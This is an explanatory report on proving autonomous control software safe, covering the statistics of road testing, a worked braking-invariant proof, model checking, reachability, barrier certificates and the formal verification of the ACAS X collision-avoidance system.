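# Formal verification and bounded situation modelling for safety-critical autonomous control software

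## What must be guaranteed, and why can road testing not guarantee it?

Autonomous control software senses, decides and acts on a physical machine without a human approving each action. It operates driverless taxis, unmanned aircraft, metro trains and some ships. Engineers call such software safety-critical because a fault in it can injure or kill people, so someone has to show that it is safe before anyone relies on it. One way to try to show this is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program, or a model of it, satisfies a precisely stated property in every case the model allows. Another is to restrict the machine to situations that its developers have listed and modelled, and to show that it is safe in those. This second approach appears in the literature as operational design domains and scenario-based assurance, and "bounded situation modelling" is used here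 to cover both.

Formal verification and bounded situation modelling are both laborious. They exist because simple arithmetic shows a problem with the obvious alternative, which is to drive the vehicle and count the crashes.

### One car on one street

A driverless taxi is travelling at 30 miles an hour down a wet city street at night when a pedestrian steps out between two parked vans. The software first turns raw camera, radar and laser readings into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label (perception). It then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds (prediction), chooses a manoeuvre, here hard braking (decision), and converts that choice into brake pressure and steering angle (actuation). As the taxi slows, the sensors take new readings of the changed scene and the cycle repeats, many times a second.

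Any stage can fail while the others work correctly. The perception stage may misclassify the pedestrian as a reflection in a puddle, the prediction stage may wrongly predict that she will stop at the kerb, or the decision stage may overestimate the tyres' grip.

A hazard is a state of the machine and its surroundings from which harm can follow, such as a taxi being closer to a pedestrian than its stopping distance. A specification states precisely what the software must always or never do. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) give the example of a rule that a car must stop at least ten feet away on seeing a pedestrian. In this rule, "seeing" concerns sensor signals, "stop" concerns a choice, and the ten feet depend on the brakes. They argue that checking any one of these may be feasible, but combining the checks into a claim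 about the whole car is much harder.

Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, while validation means checking whether the specification is right. If the specification requires a taxi to stop ten feet short of pedestrians, a taxi that always does so passes verification, but it may still fail validation if it stops across a tram line.

Whoever verifies the taxi must also make assumptions about the world, for example that the brakes deliver some minimum deceleration on wet asphalt, that the sensors detect an adult at sixty metres, and that no pedestrian moves faster than a sprinter. These assumptions make up the environment model. The operational design domain (ODD) is the developer's statement of the conditions in which the system is designed to work, covering roads, weather, speeds, hours and traffic. Within the ODD, a situation is one combination of conditions,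 such as a wet road at night with parked vans and a pedestrian. A scenario is a sequence of situations over time, including the actions of the taxi and everyone else.

Safety requirements are often first stated as frequencies. Leahy and colleagues give the hypothetical example of less than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Checking such a requirement directly would mean putting a great many unverified cars on the road to collect the data.

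### The arithmetic of test miles

Suppose that every mile carries the same probability *p* of a fatal crash, and that one mile has no influence on the next. The probability of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show that a fleet's rate lies below *p*, its operator must drive so far that a fleet with rate *p* would probably not have come through clean. Let "probably not" mean one chance in twenty, the usual 95 per cent confidence level:

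(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. With *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the formula gives *n* = 275 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

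Stricter tests require more driving. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent takes 8.8 billion miles if the cars are as safe as human drivers. If the cars are actually 20 per cent safer, an operator who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the same level of confidence needs 11 billion miles, or about five centuries of driving for the same hundred cars. The human benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and NHTSA, the American road safety agency, puts it at 1.19 for 2024 and 1.10 for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026).

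More common events are far easier to measure. Americans report 77 injuries for every 100 million miles they drive, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would show a rate no worse than that.

Part of this argument is out of date. In 2016 no one was known to have a hundred self-driving cars; Google's fleet had 55 and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports growth of about 50 million miles a quarter, so the total must have passed 275 million within weeks.

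Waymo's driving record goes a good way towards showing that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of the American car insurers, studied 50 million of the earlier miles and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, so the lower rate can't be dismissed as self-interested reporting by Waymo.

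Waymo's mileage is still too low to show that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after a passing car struck him and drove off. The software does not seem to have been at fault, but the human rate counts every death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison must include this one. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, a single death raises the requirement from 275 million miles, which assumes no deaths, to about 435 million. Even with that many miles, the comparison would be uneven, because Waymo's figures cover city streets in five metropolitan areas, while the benchmark averages over every kind of road in the country. Clubic adds that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

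Waymo also gathered much of its mileage while selling rides to the public. It sells more than 500,000 a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Those miles are good evidence about cars already in service, but they could not have justified the decision to deploy those cars.

An average also hides where failures occur. In the insurers' study, Waymo's cars crashed far less often than human drivers overall, but their crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly complains in Infobae that aggregate safety figures can make edge cases seem less important.

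### Software that must almost never fail

The problem is worse for aircraft. Life-critical computer systems have traditionally been required to have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ over a mission of one to ten hours. In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long testing to that standard would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours corresponds to one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. A single unit on a test bench would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before it failed, and ten thousand units running side by side would need 114 years. The American road death rate, assuming an speed of 25 miles an hour, is roughly 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 2,700 times higher than that failure rate.

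One could try to show that a program meets the target by extrapolating from test results. Developers test the program, repair it when it fails and test it again, and statisticians fit a curve to the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. But the fitted curve predicted that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the twenty-third alone would take some 340,000 years to appear.

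Redundancy works for hardware, but how much it helps software depends on whether different versions of a program fail independently. Suppose separate teams write three versions and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers working from the same specification tend to make mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. Coincident failures were so much more common than independence predicts that they could reject it at the 99 per cent level. For more reliable software, testing cannot establish independence. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 10⁵ hours and fail together once in 10⁷ hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint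 failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

The argument has limits, and its proponents acknowledge one of them. A system that receives one input a month, and that engineers can test much faster than real time, would need only 16 days of testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts that it is practical in every case. Neither point helps much with the taxi, because real-time control software commonly runs ten to a hundred cycles a second and the taxi's inputs come from a street.

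Repairing the software makes its past mileage harder to use as evidence. Butler and Finelli treat each corrected program as a new program, and the formula (1 − *p*)^*n* requires the same view, because it uses one *p* for all *n* miles. An update may lower *p*, or it may raise it by fixing one fault and introducing another. The old miles are evidence about the new version only to the extent that someone can argue, on grounds other than the mileage, that the change did no harm. Suppose a fleet gets new driving software every quarter and covers 50 million miles in that time without a death. Counted most strictly, those miles support only the claim that each version's death rate is below 3 in 50 million, or 6 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human rate. Pooling the miles from all versions gives a much lower limit, but it assumes that the updates did no harm. The right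 figure presumably lies between these two, but the data do not determine where.

### Two ways round the problem

Road testing covers only some of the states that a system can reach, whereas a proof covers every state in a model, even when there are infinitely many. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, describe the most common approach as an exhaustive check of a system's behaviours against a logical specification. Such a check covers a coincidence that occurs once in ten billion hours as fully as one that occurs every morning, while road testing is likely to miss the rare one. Engineers can have the result before the system carries any passengers. If the check fails, it can produce the sequence of events that violated the specification. After an update, engineers can repeat the analysis on the new version without repeating the road tests.

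The open road is too varied to model in full, so developers restrict the conditions in which the vehicle may operate. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, argue that an operational design domain (ODD) replaces an infinite range of conditions with a defined set of parameters, which developers and assessors can work through systematically with much less physical testing. For example, developers need no evidence about snow for a taxi that never drives in it. Engineers can also stage rare situations once they have listed them. The pedestrian between the vans might appear once in a million miles of ordinary driving, but engineers can simulate her a thousand times in an afternoon, at different speeds and in different clothes. On a test track, they can use a person or a dummy to test the real sensors and perception software, which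 are hard to cover with proofs. Developers must still judge what to leave out. Skoglund and colleagues acknowledge that the method often cuts off a long tail of increasingly improbable situations, at a point where the chance of having omitted a seriously dangerous one is low enough.

Developers often combine formal proof with an operational design domain (ODD), which can supply the assumptions the proof needs, such as a top speed or a worst permitted road surface. Fisher and colleagues divide the work by layer, using formal verification for the high-level choices, mathematical analysis and simulation for the continuous control beneath them, and tests in real environments for the hardware.

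Both methods depend on a model, and no model of a street is complete. Fisher and colleagues therefore set out to prove only that the software never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, and they leave open whether the belief is correct. Leahy and colleagues point out that designers cannot model aspects of the environment that they do not know about. If black ice halves the braking that a proof assumed, the taxi can hit the pedestrian even though the theorem is still true, and if nobody listed black ice among the road surfaces, no test in the catalogue will have covered it. On Butler and Finelli's argument, no feasible amount of testing could show that formally verified software fails less often than software developed by other methods at the levels of reliability that aircraft require, so the case for proof also has to rest on reasoning.

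## How does a proof about control software work?

A car drives towards a stationary obstacle on a straight road, and its software must prevent a collision. This case is small enough to prove on paper but contains most of what larger proofs need. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) proves a version with a stop sign in place of the obstacle. KeYmaera is a theorem prover, a program that helps people build a proof and checks every step.

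### The braking proof

Let *d* be the distance to the obstacle and *v* the car's speed. The brakes slow the car by *b* metres per second every second, and the engine can speed it up by at most *A*. The software reads its sensors and chooses an acceleration at least once every *e* seconds, and that choice applies until the next reading.

The safety property is *d* ≥ 0. One might hope to show that if this holds at one reading then it holds at the next, but that is false. A car one metre from the obstacle at 20 metres per second satisfies *d* ≥ 0 and hits the obstacle about a twentieth of a second later. The proof needs a stronger condition, one that excludes states in which it is already too late to brake. A car braking from speed *v* stops after *v*/*b* seconds and covers *v*²/(2*b*) metres, so the natural candidate is

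*v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *d*

A proof by invariant has three parts: a condition holds at the start, each control cycle preserves it, and it implies the safety property. The first two parts make the condition an invariant, so it always holds. Here the first part is an assumption about where the car begins. The third follows immediately because *v*²/(2*b*) is never negative. The second takes some work and depends on what the controller is allowed to do.

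This controller may always brake, and a car that has stopped may stay where it is. It may accelerate only if

*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A**e*²/2 + *e**v*)

Suppose the car brakes. After *t* seconds it has covered *vt* − *bt*²/2 metres and its speed is *v* − *bt*. Its new braking distance is (*v* − *bt*)²/(2*b*), which multiplies out to *v*²/(2*b*) − (*vt* − *bt*²/2). The braking distance has therefore shrunk by the distance covered, so both sides of the invariant fall by the same amount and it still holds.

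Now suppose it accelerates. After *t* seconds the car has covered *vt* + *At*²/2 metres, and its speed is *v* + *At*. Its braking distance has grown to *v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b*)(*vt* + *At*²/2). The original *d* must cover both the ground already used and this longer braking distance, so the invariant holds at time *t* if

*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*At*²/2 + *vt*)

The right-hand side grows with *t*, so the worst case is the end of the cycle, and setting *t* = *e* gives the controller's rule for accelerating. Every cycle therefore preserves the invariant, including one that ends early because a sensor reading arrives ahead of time. By induction, the invariant holds after any number of cycles.

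Take a car at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles an hour) with *b* = 6, *A* = 2 and *e* = 0.1. Its braking distance is 400/12, or 33.3 metres. The second term is (2/6 + 1)(0.01 + 2), or 2.7 metres. The software may accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 36.0 metres away. If it accelerates at exactly that distance, a tenth of a second later the car is travelling at 20.2 metres per second with 34.0 metres left, and its braking distance is also 34.0 metres. The car must brake from then on, and it stops just as it reaches the obstacle.

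At 35 metres the invariant still holds, because the car could stop in 33.3 metres. But if the software accelerated for one cycle from there, the car would hit the obstacle at about 3.5 metres per second even if it then braked fully. A controller that checked only the invariant before accelerating would therefore be unsafe unless its sensors monitored the road continuously. Adding a fixed safety margin does not solve the problem, as Quesel and colleagues point out. The margin needed grows with speed, from 2.7 metres at 20 metres per second to 5.3 at 40. It also grows with the length of the cycle. At 20 metres per second, a half-second cycle would raise the total distance needed from 36.0 metres to 47.0.

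The proof doesn't depend on the four numbers and holds for every positive *b*, *A* and *e*. The invariant is also as permissive as possible, because if it fails, no software can stop the car before the line. Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, proves that full braking keeps the car short of a stop line if and only if *v*² ≤ 2*bd*, which is the invariant rearranged.

### Searching a finite model

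Real control software has far too many cases to check by hand. Model checking automates the case analysis, provided the model is finite. An engineer describes the software as a set of variables, each with finitely many values, and a rule that gives the possible next states from each state. The engineer then writes the property in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. *Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, 2010) uses linear temporal logic, in which □*p* means *p* holds now and in every later state, and ◇*p* means *p* holds now or in some later state. "The taxi never touches a pedestrian" has the form □*p*. "Whenever the taxi receives a stop command, it eventually stops" becomes □(command → ◇stopped).

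The model checker determines which behaviours would violate the property and searches the model for one of them. If there is none, the property holds in the model. Otherwise, the tool prints the sequence of states that leads to the violation, called a counterexample trace. If the property requires an event to happen eventually, the trace ends in a loop that the system could repeat for ever without the event occurring.

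A loop of this kind occurred in Alice, the driverless van that Wongpiromsarn's team at Caltech entered in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge. The path planner commanded a sharp left turn from low speed. To protect the hardware, another component limited how fast the steering could move at low speed, so the van strayed from its path. The obstacle-avoidance component then slowed it down, and the cycle began again. Alice stuttered in the middle of an intersection and nearly caused a collision. Thousands of hours of simulation and more than three hundred miles of field tests had not revealed the fault, which appeared only when several components interacted in a specific way.

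Searching all such interactions takes a lot of computation. A model that rounds the braking car's distance to whole metres up to 100 and its speed to whole metres per second up to 30 has 3,131 states, which a computer can search in an instant. A second car with its own distance and speed raises the total to 9.8 million, and a third raises it to about 31 billion. This growth is called the state explosion problem. Concurrent software also causes it: Alice ran about 200 threads on 25 processors, and a checker has to allow for every order in which their steps can interleave. Rounding also needs care, because a model that rounds 20.4 metres per second down to 20 contains a car that stops sooner than the real one.

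Bounded model checking reduces the work by looking only at the first *k* steps. Write *I* for the starting condition, *T* for the rule linking one state to the next and *P* for the safety property. The tool then builds the formula

*I*(*s*₀) ∧ *T*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ (¬*P*(*s*₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬*P*(*s*ₖ))

and passes it to a solver, which looks for states that make it true. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, then no violation occurs within *k* steps. With ten cycles a second, *k* = 50 covers five seconds of driving, and a crash in the sixth second would go unnoticed. The result extends to all time only if someone also shows that every reachable state turns up within *k* steps, or finds an invariant. The method is therefore much better at finding bugs than at ruling them out.

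### Theorem proving for software and motion together

Alice's fault depended on how far the steering wheel could turn in a given time, and the braking proof depended on distances and speeds that vary continuously. A hybrid system is a model that combines discrete software decisions with continuous physical motion. Such models have infinitely many states, and Platzer notes that even for very simple classes of them, no algorithm is guaranteed to confirm every safe system or to expose every unsafe one. Exceptions include systems whose continuous variables are all clocks. Safety is decidable for these systems, and tools such as Uppaal check it automatically.

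Theorem provers accept the limit and let a person help. KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X use differential dynamic logic, in which engineers write the software and the physics as one program. The braking theorem looks like this:

(*v* ≥ 0 ∧ *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *d* ∧ *A* ≥ 0 ∧ *b* > 0 ∧ *e* > 0) → [(control ; motion)∗] *d* ≥ 0

The part in square brackets is the program. "Control" chooses an acceleration *a* under the rules above. "Motion" lets the car move for at most *e* seconds according to the differential equations *d*′ = −*v* and *v*′ = *a*, where the dash marks a rate of change. It stops before *v* becomes negative, because braking does not make a car reverse. The star means that the pair repeats any number of times. The brackets mean "after every possible run", so the formula means that if the conditions on the left hold at the start, *d* ≥ 0 holds however often the loop runs.

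The prover breaks the formula into parts, using one rule for each program construct. If the software has a choice between two actions, both must be safe, so the goal splits in two. A loop becomes the three tasks of a proof by invariant. The prover replaces a differential equation with its solution if the solution is a polynomial, as it is for constant acceleration, and considers every duration the model allows. Only inequalities between real numbers are left, and a procedure called quantifier elimination can determine whether any of these is true.

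This last step can be very slow, because its worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. A realistic braking formula would include torque, mass, friction and air resistance, which Quesel and colleagues count as five extra variables. They suggest replacing it with a braking force that can take any value between a lower and an upper limit. This adds only one variable and makes the theorem more general, because it covers every brake within the limits.

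A general proof can also apply to many programs. In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022), an ordinary driving controller may request any acceleration within the car's limits, and a small safety controller either passes the request on or overrides it with maximum braking. The safety proof does not depend on how the ordinary controller makes its decisions. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), Prebet, Teuber and Platzer call such a set of permitted actions a control envelope and use one to check a controller learned from data. Their proof covers two cars in a single motorway lane and holds for a trip of any length.

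A person usually has to supply the invariants. In a small KeYmaera X file from Mitsch's *ARCH-COMP25 Hybrid Systems Theorem Proving*, the user writes the invariant *v* ≥ 0 next to the loop, and the prover can then finish by itself. Invariants for larger systems can take an expert a long time to find. A failed proof attempt may reveal a missing condition. Quesel and colleagues removed the condition on accelerating from their stop-sign controller and tried to prove it safe. The prover could not prove an inequality requiring *b* to be at least *v*² divided by twice the remaining distance, which is the missing braking condition. It also produced a counterexample in which a car starts 23 metres before the sign at a speed of 986 and is nearly 76 metres past it a tenth of a second later. The model did not rule out this speed, although no car can reach it.

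### Following sets of states

Reachability analysis needs less help from a person. A tool starts with the set of all possible starting states, rather than following one run of the system at a time, and computes a set that contains every state the system can reach in the next short interval. It then repeats this for each later interval. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for the period covered. The exact sets usually have complicated shapes, so tools enclose them in simpler ones such as boxes or polyhedra. This over-approximation adds states that the real system never enters, which can cause false alarms but can't make the tool miss an unsafe state that the system can reach.

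Suppose a crude tool analyses the braking car in steps of a tenth of a second and, to be safe, assumes that the car covers each step at the speed it had when the step began. If the car brakes from 20 metres per second, the tool calculates a stopping distance of up to 34.3 metres, while the true distance is 33.3 metres. If the obstacle is 34 metres away, the tool reports a possible collision that can't happen, so someone has to inspect each alarm and decide whether it is real. Steps of a hundredth of a second cut the error to about ten centimetres but take ten times as many calculations.

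The analysis can also work backwards from the unsafe states to find every state that leads to them. For a car under full braking, these are the states where *v*²/(2*b*) > *d*, which are exactly the states that the invariant excludes.

Tools such as SpaceEx handle systems with linear equations, but they may never finish, because the set of reached states can keep growing. For nonlinear systems, Flow∗ and similar tools stop at a chosen time and after a chosen number of software decisions. They also need numerical ranges for their variables. A reachability tool can show that a car with *b* between 6 and 7 stays safe for ten seconds, while the braking theorem covers every positive *b* and has no time limit. However, the reachability tool doesn't require its user to find an invariant.

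### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate gives a safety proof without computing any reachable sets. It is a function *B* of the system's state that meets three conditions:

- *B* ≤ 0 in every starting state
- *B* > 0 in every unsafe state
- *B* never increases as the system runs

A run from a starting state to an unsafe one would have to raise *B* from zero or less to above zero, and the third condition rules that out. For continuous motion, engineers check this condition by using the differential equations to show that the rate of change of *B* is never positive. In a hybrid system, the software's sudden changes must not increase *B* either.

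For the braking car, let *B* = *v*²/(2*b*) − *d*. The invariant makes *B* ≤ 0 at the start, and *B* is positive whenever *d* is negative. Under braking, *v*²/(2*b*) and *d* both fall at rate *v*, so *B* stays constant and all three conditions hold. Under acceleration, *B* rises at rate *v*(*A*/*b* + 1), so the third condition fails. Over one cycle, as *v* grows, *B* rises by (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A**e*²/2 + *e**v*). The controller requires this much extra distance before it accelerates, which keeps *B* from rising above zero before the next decision.

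Computers can search for barrier certificates. Wongpiromsarn describes a method for systems in which polynomials describe both the motion and the safe and unsafe sets. The conditions for a certificate then require certain polynomials never to be negative. One way to guarantee this is to write each as a sum of squares, as in *x*² − 2*x* + 2 = (*x* − 1)² + 1. An optimisation program searches for coefficients that make this possible. If it finds none, the system may still be safe, because a polynomial of higher degree might work, or because some polynomials that are never negative cannot be written as sums of squares.

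Theorem provers use the same idea when the equations of motion are inconvenient to solve. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) includes a braking proof in which an estimate *y* must stay above a quantity *f*(*x*) that varies with the car's position *x*. The estimate grows at rate *kv* and the quantity at rate *vf*′(*x*), so it is enough to show that the slope *f*′ never exceeds *k*. In *Hybrid Theorem Proving of Aerospace Systems*, Ghorbal, Jeannin and colleagues treat a harder case, in which two aircraft turn in flight. The formulas for the aircraft's paths contain sines and cosines, for which no general decision procedure exists. The researchers instead generate functions of the aircraft's positions and headings that stay constant throughout a manoeuvre, and derive from them a test of whether a turn is safe. The study leaves out wind and sensor error.

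### Proving the code itself

The report so far concerns a model, but a car runs a program written in a language such as C or Ada, and a programmer can implement a correct rule incorrectly. To catch such errors, the programmer gives each function a contract, which consists of a precondition that must hold when the function is called and a postcondition that must hold when it returns. A tool then generates logical formulas from the function's code and passes them to an automatic prover. If the formulas are true, the postcondition follows from the precondition.

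The function that chooses the car's acceleration might have this contract:

- precondition: *v* ≥ 0 and *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *d*
- postcondition: the result is −*b*, or it is 0 and *v* = 0, or it is *A* and *d* satisfies the condition for accelerating

The postcondition is the control rule from the braking proof, so the contract links the program to the theorem. The tool checks each function separately. When one function calls another, the tool uses only the called function's contract, not its code. A programmer can therefore rewrite a function without invalidating proofs about its callers, as long as the new code satisfies the contract.

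Proof at this level can catch errors that a model over the real numbers doesn't contain. Suppose the program stores speed in centimetres per second as a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. Twenty metres per second is stored as 2,000, but its square, 4,000,000, is too large, so the program could compute a braking distance that is far too short. A prover that checks for overflow would reject the function until the programmer used a larger type. Floating-point rounding causes smaller errors, which matter when a car is right at the 36.0-metre limit.

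Programmers have to write the contracts and supply an invariant for nearly every loop. A contract about acceleration also does not show that accelerating is safe, because only a proof about the car's motion can do that. In *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods*, Selvaraj (2022) applies several methods to one piece of decision-making software, a Lateral State Manager. The methods include model checking and contracts in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proof. Selvaraj concludes that proving an automated driving system correct takes an integrated approach, which seems right given how little the methods overlap.

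### When failure has a probability

The braking proof assumes that the sensors always work. If they sometimes fail, the theorem "the car never crashes" is probably false, and engineers need to know how likely a crash is. They can calculate this with probabilistic model checking. The model is a Markov chain, a finite set of states with steps between them, where the probability of each step depends only on the current state.

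In an invented example, a sensor has three states: working, blind and failed. In each cycle, a working sensor goes blind with probability 0.001. A blind sensor recovers with probability 0.9, stays blind with probability 0.09 and fails with probability 0.01. The requirement is that the probability of failure within 50 cycles is below 0.001.

The tool works backwards from the deadline. With no steps left, the probability of failure is 1 in the failed state and 0 in the other two. For each additional step, the tool calculates a state's probability of failure by averaging the probabilities already found for its possible next states, weighted by how likely each is. With one step left, the probability for the blind state is 0.9 × 0 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. After fifty rounds, the probability for a sensor that starts out working is about 0.00054, so the requirement holds.

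This calculation covers all the chain's runs at once, whereas a simulation would estimate the figure from a sample. It can therefore handle probabilities far too small to observe, including the one-in-a-billion targets that Butler and Finelli showed to be out of reach of testing. But the difficulty they described remains, because the step probabilities must still be obtained separately. If sensors really go blind with probability 0.002, the result is about 0.00107 and the requirement fails. The result also depends on the time limit. Fifty steps last five seconds at ten cycles a second, and over an hour the original sensor would have about a one in three chance of failure. Large chains also suffer from state explosion, as other finite models do.

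When the model leaves a choice open, such as whether a pedestrian steps out, engineers can use a Markov decision process, which assigns probabilities to some steps and leaves others open. The tool then calculates the highest probability of failure across all possible sequences of the open choices.

### If the assumptions hold, the property holds

Each of these methods proves that a property holds if certain assumptions hold. Wongpiromsarn writes that formal verification in general guarantees a property over all executions, provided that the actual system behaves as its model does. In the braking theorem, the formula includes the assumption about the starting distance, while the model includes the assumptions that the obstacle doesn't move, the sensors measure *d* and *v* exactly, and the brakes deliver *b*, which software cannot ensure. Prebet and colleagues state many of their assumptions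 explicitly: neither car reverses or exceeds the speed limit, the controlled car can always brake with at least a stated force, and it observes its surroundings at least every *T* seconds.

Engineers can combine proofs of this form by using the conclusion of one as an assumption in another. Suppose someone proves that the perception software reports every stationary obstacle before it is within sixty metres. With *b* = 6, the braking theorem's starting condition then holds at any speed up to 26.8 metres per second, the square root of 2 × 6 × 60. The combined result no longer needs the assumption that the car starts at a safe distance, but it now depends on the assumptions in the perception proof.

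An "if" statement is also true whenever its first half is false, which can make a proof worthless. Quesel and colleagues give the example of a controller that may act only when *a*² < 0. No real number meets this condition, so the model has no runs through that step, and every safety property holds there because no run can violate it.

A subtler version appears in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022). In one of its models, the obstacle may take a new position in every cycle, as long as the car could still brake in time to avoid it. This assumption is meant to exclude crashes that no controller could prevent, but it applies again after every decision the controller makes. If a faulty controller drives too close to the obstacle, the model discards the runs in which that would lead to a crash, so the proof succeeds even though the controller is unsafe.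 The braking proof above avoids this problem by assuming a safe distance only at the start and requiring the controller to preserve it in every later cycle.

Engineers can guard against empty proofs by always giving the controller one unconditional option, such as braking, so that the model never gets stuck. They can also prove that the system can do something useful. A car that never moves satisfies the braking theorem, so Platzer also proves that the stop-line car can reach any given point on the road if the stop line is suitably placed.

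## What has been proved about industrial controllers, and what did the proofs find?

Quesel and colleagues designed their stop-sign controller so that they could prove it safe, but industrial engineers design controllers to do a job well, and anyone verifying one afterwards has to take it as it is. The most detailed attempt to verify an industrial controller concerns ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration set out to develop it as the successor to TCAS, which large passenger aircraft already had to carry.

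ACAS X advises a pilot, so strictly it is not autonomous control software. The difference matters less than it seems because the pilot has only seconds to respond, and the verification models her as a component with a reaction time and a minimum acceleration.

### A table with 29 million regions

The aircraft carrying ACAS X is called the ownship, and the other aircraft is called the intruder. A near mid-air collision occurs when they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so the intruder must stay out of a puck-shaped region centred on the ownship. ACAS X has 16 vertical advisories to prevent this, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more". When the pilot need not act, it displays "clear of conflict".

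ACAS X takes its advice from a precomputed table. The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for each advisory, because needless alarms distract pilots. An optimisation program then calculated a score for every advisory at every point on a grid of positions and speeds. In flight, the system interpolates between the surrounding grid points and chooses the advisory with the highest score.

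In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues report that the table has 29,212,664 interpolation regions in five dimensions, and judge it too complex to verify directly. A theorem prover would have to treat each region as a separate case with its own formula for blending the scores at 32 grid points. An encounter also passes through many regions, because the aircraft keep moving and the system can issue new advice every second. A general argument cannot cover many entries at once, because the optimiser may have put quite different advice at neighbouring points.

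The advice also cannot be safe in every situation. If two aircraft are flying head-on at the same altitude and are already too close, no advice can keep them apart. A proof can show at most that the advice is safe in certain situations, and the main task is to identify them.

### Regions where the advice is safe

Jeannin's team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, started without using the table. For each advisory, they worked out where the intruder could be so that a pilot who followed the advisory would avoid a near collision. They proved these safe regions correct in KeYmaera, then checked whether the table's advice fell inside them.

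The model makes several assumptions. Neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, and the intruder also keeps a constant vertical speed. The system has exact values for all positions and speeds. The pilot starts to comply within a stated delay and then accelerates towards the advised climb rate at *a* or more, where *a* is usually a quarter of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity.

Suppose the ownship is climbing at rate *v* and the advisory tells the pilot to climb at *u* or more. If she responds at once but does the minimum, her height after *t* seconds is

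*vt* + *at*²/2 until she reaches *u*, and *ut* − (*u* − *v*)²/(2*a*) from then on.

A pilot who complies always flies on or above this path. The advisory is therefore safe if, at every moment, the intruder is either more than 500 feet to one side of an aircraft on this path or more than 100 feet below it.

Two aircraft are in level flight at the same altitude, and the pilot of one is advised to climb at 1,500 feet a minute (25 feet a second). Accelerating at *g*/4, she reaches that rate in 3.1 seconds and has gained 100 feet after 5.6 seconds. The advisory is safe if the aircraft take longer than that to come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. If she takes three seconds to respond and might accelerate downwards at *g*/3 in the meantime, the threshold rises to 17 seconds. Most of the increase comes from the possible downward acceleration.

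Aircraft seldom meet exactly head-on, but straight-line encounters can be treated as head-on ones with a smaller puck. If the intruder's path relative to the ownship would pass 300 feet to one side, the puck's radius becomes √(500² − 300²), or 400 feet.

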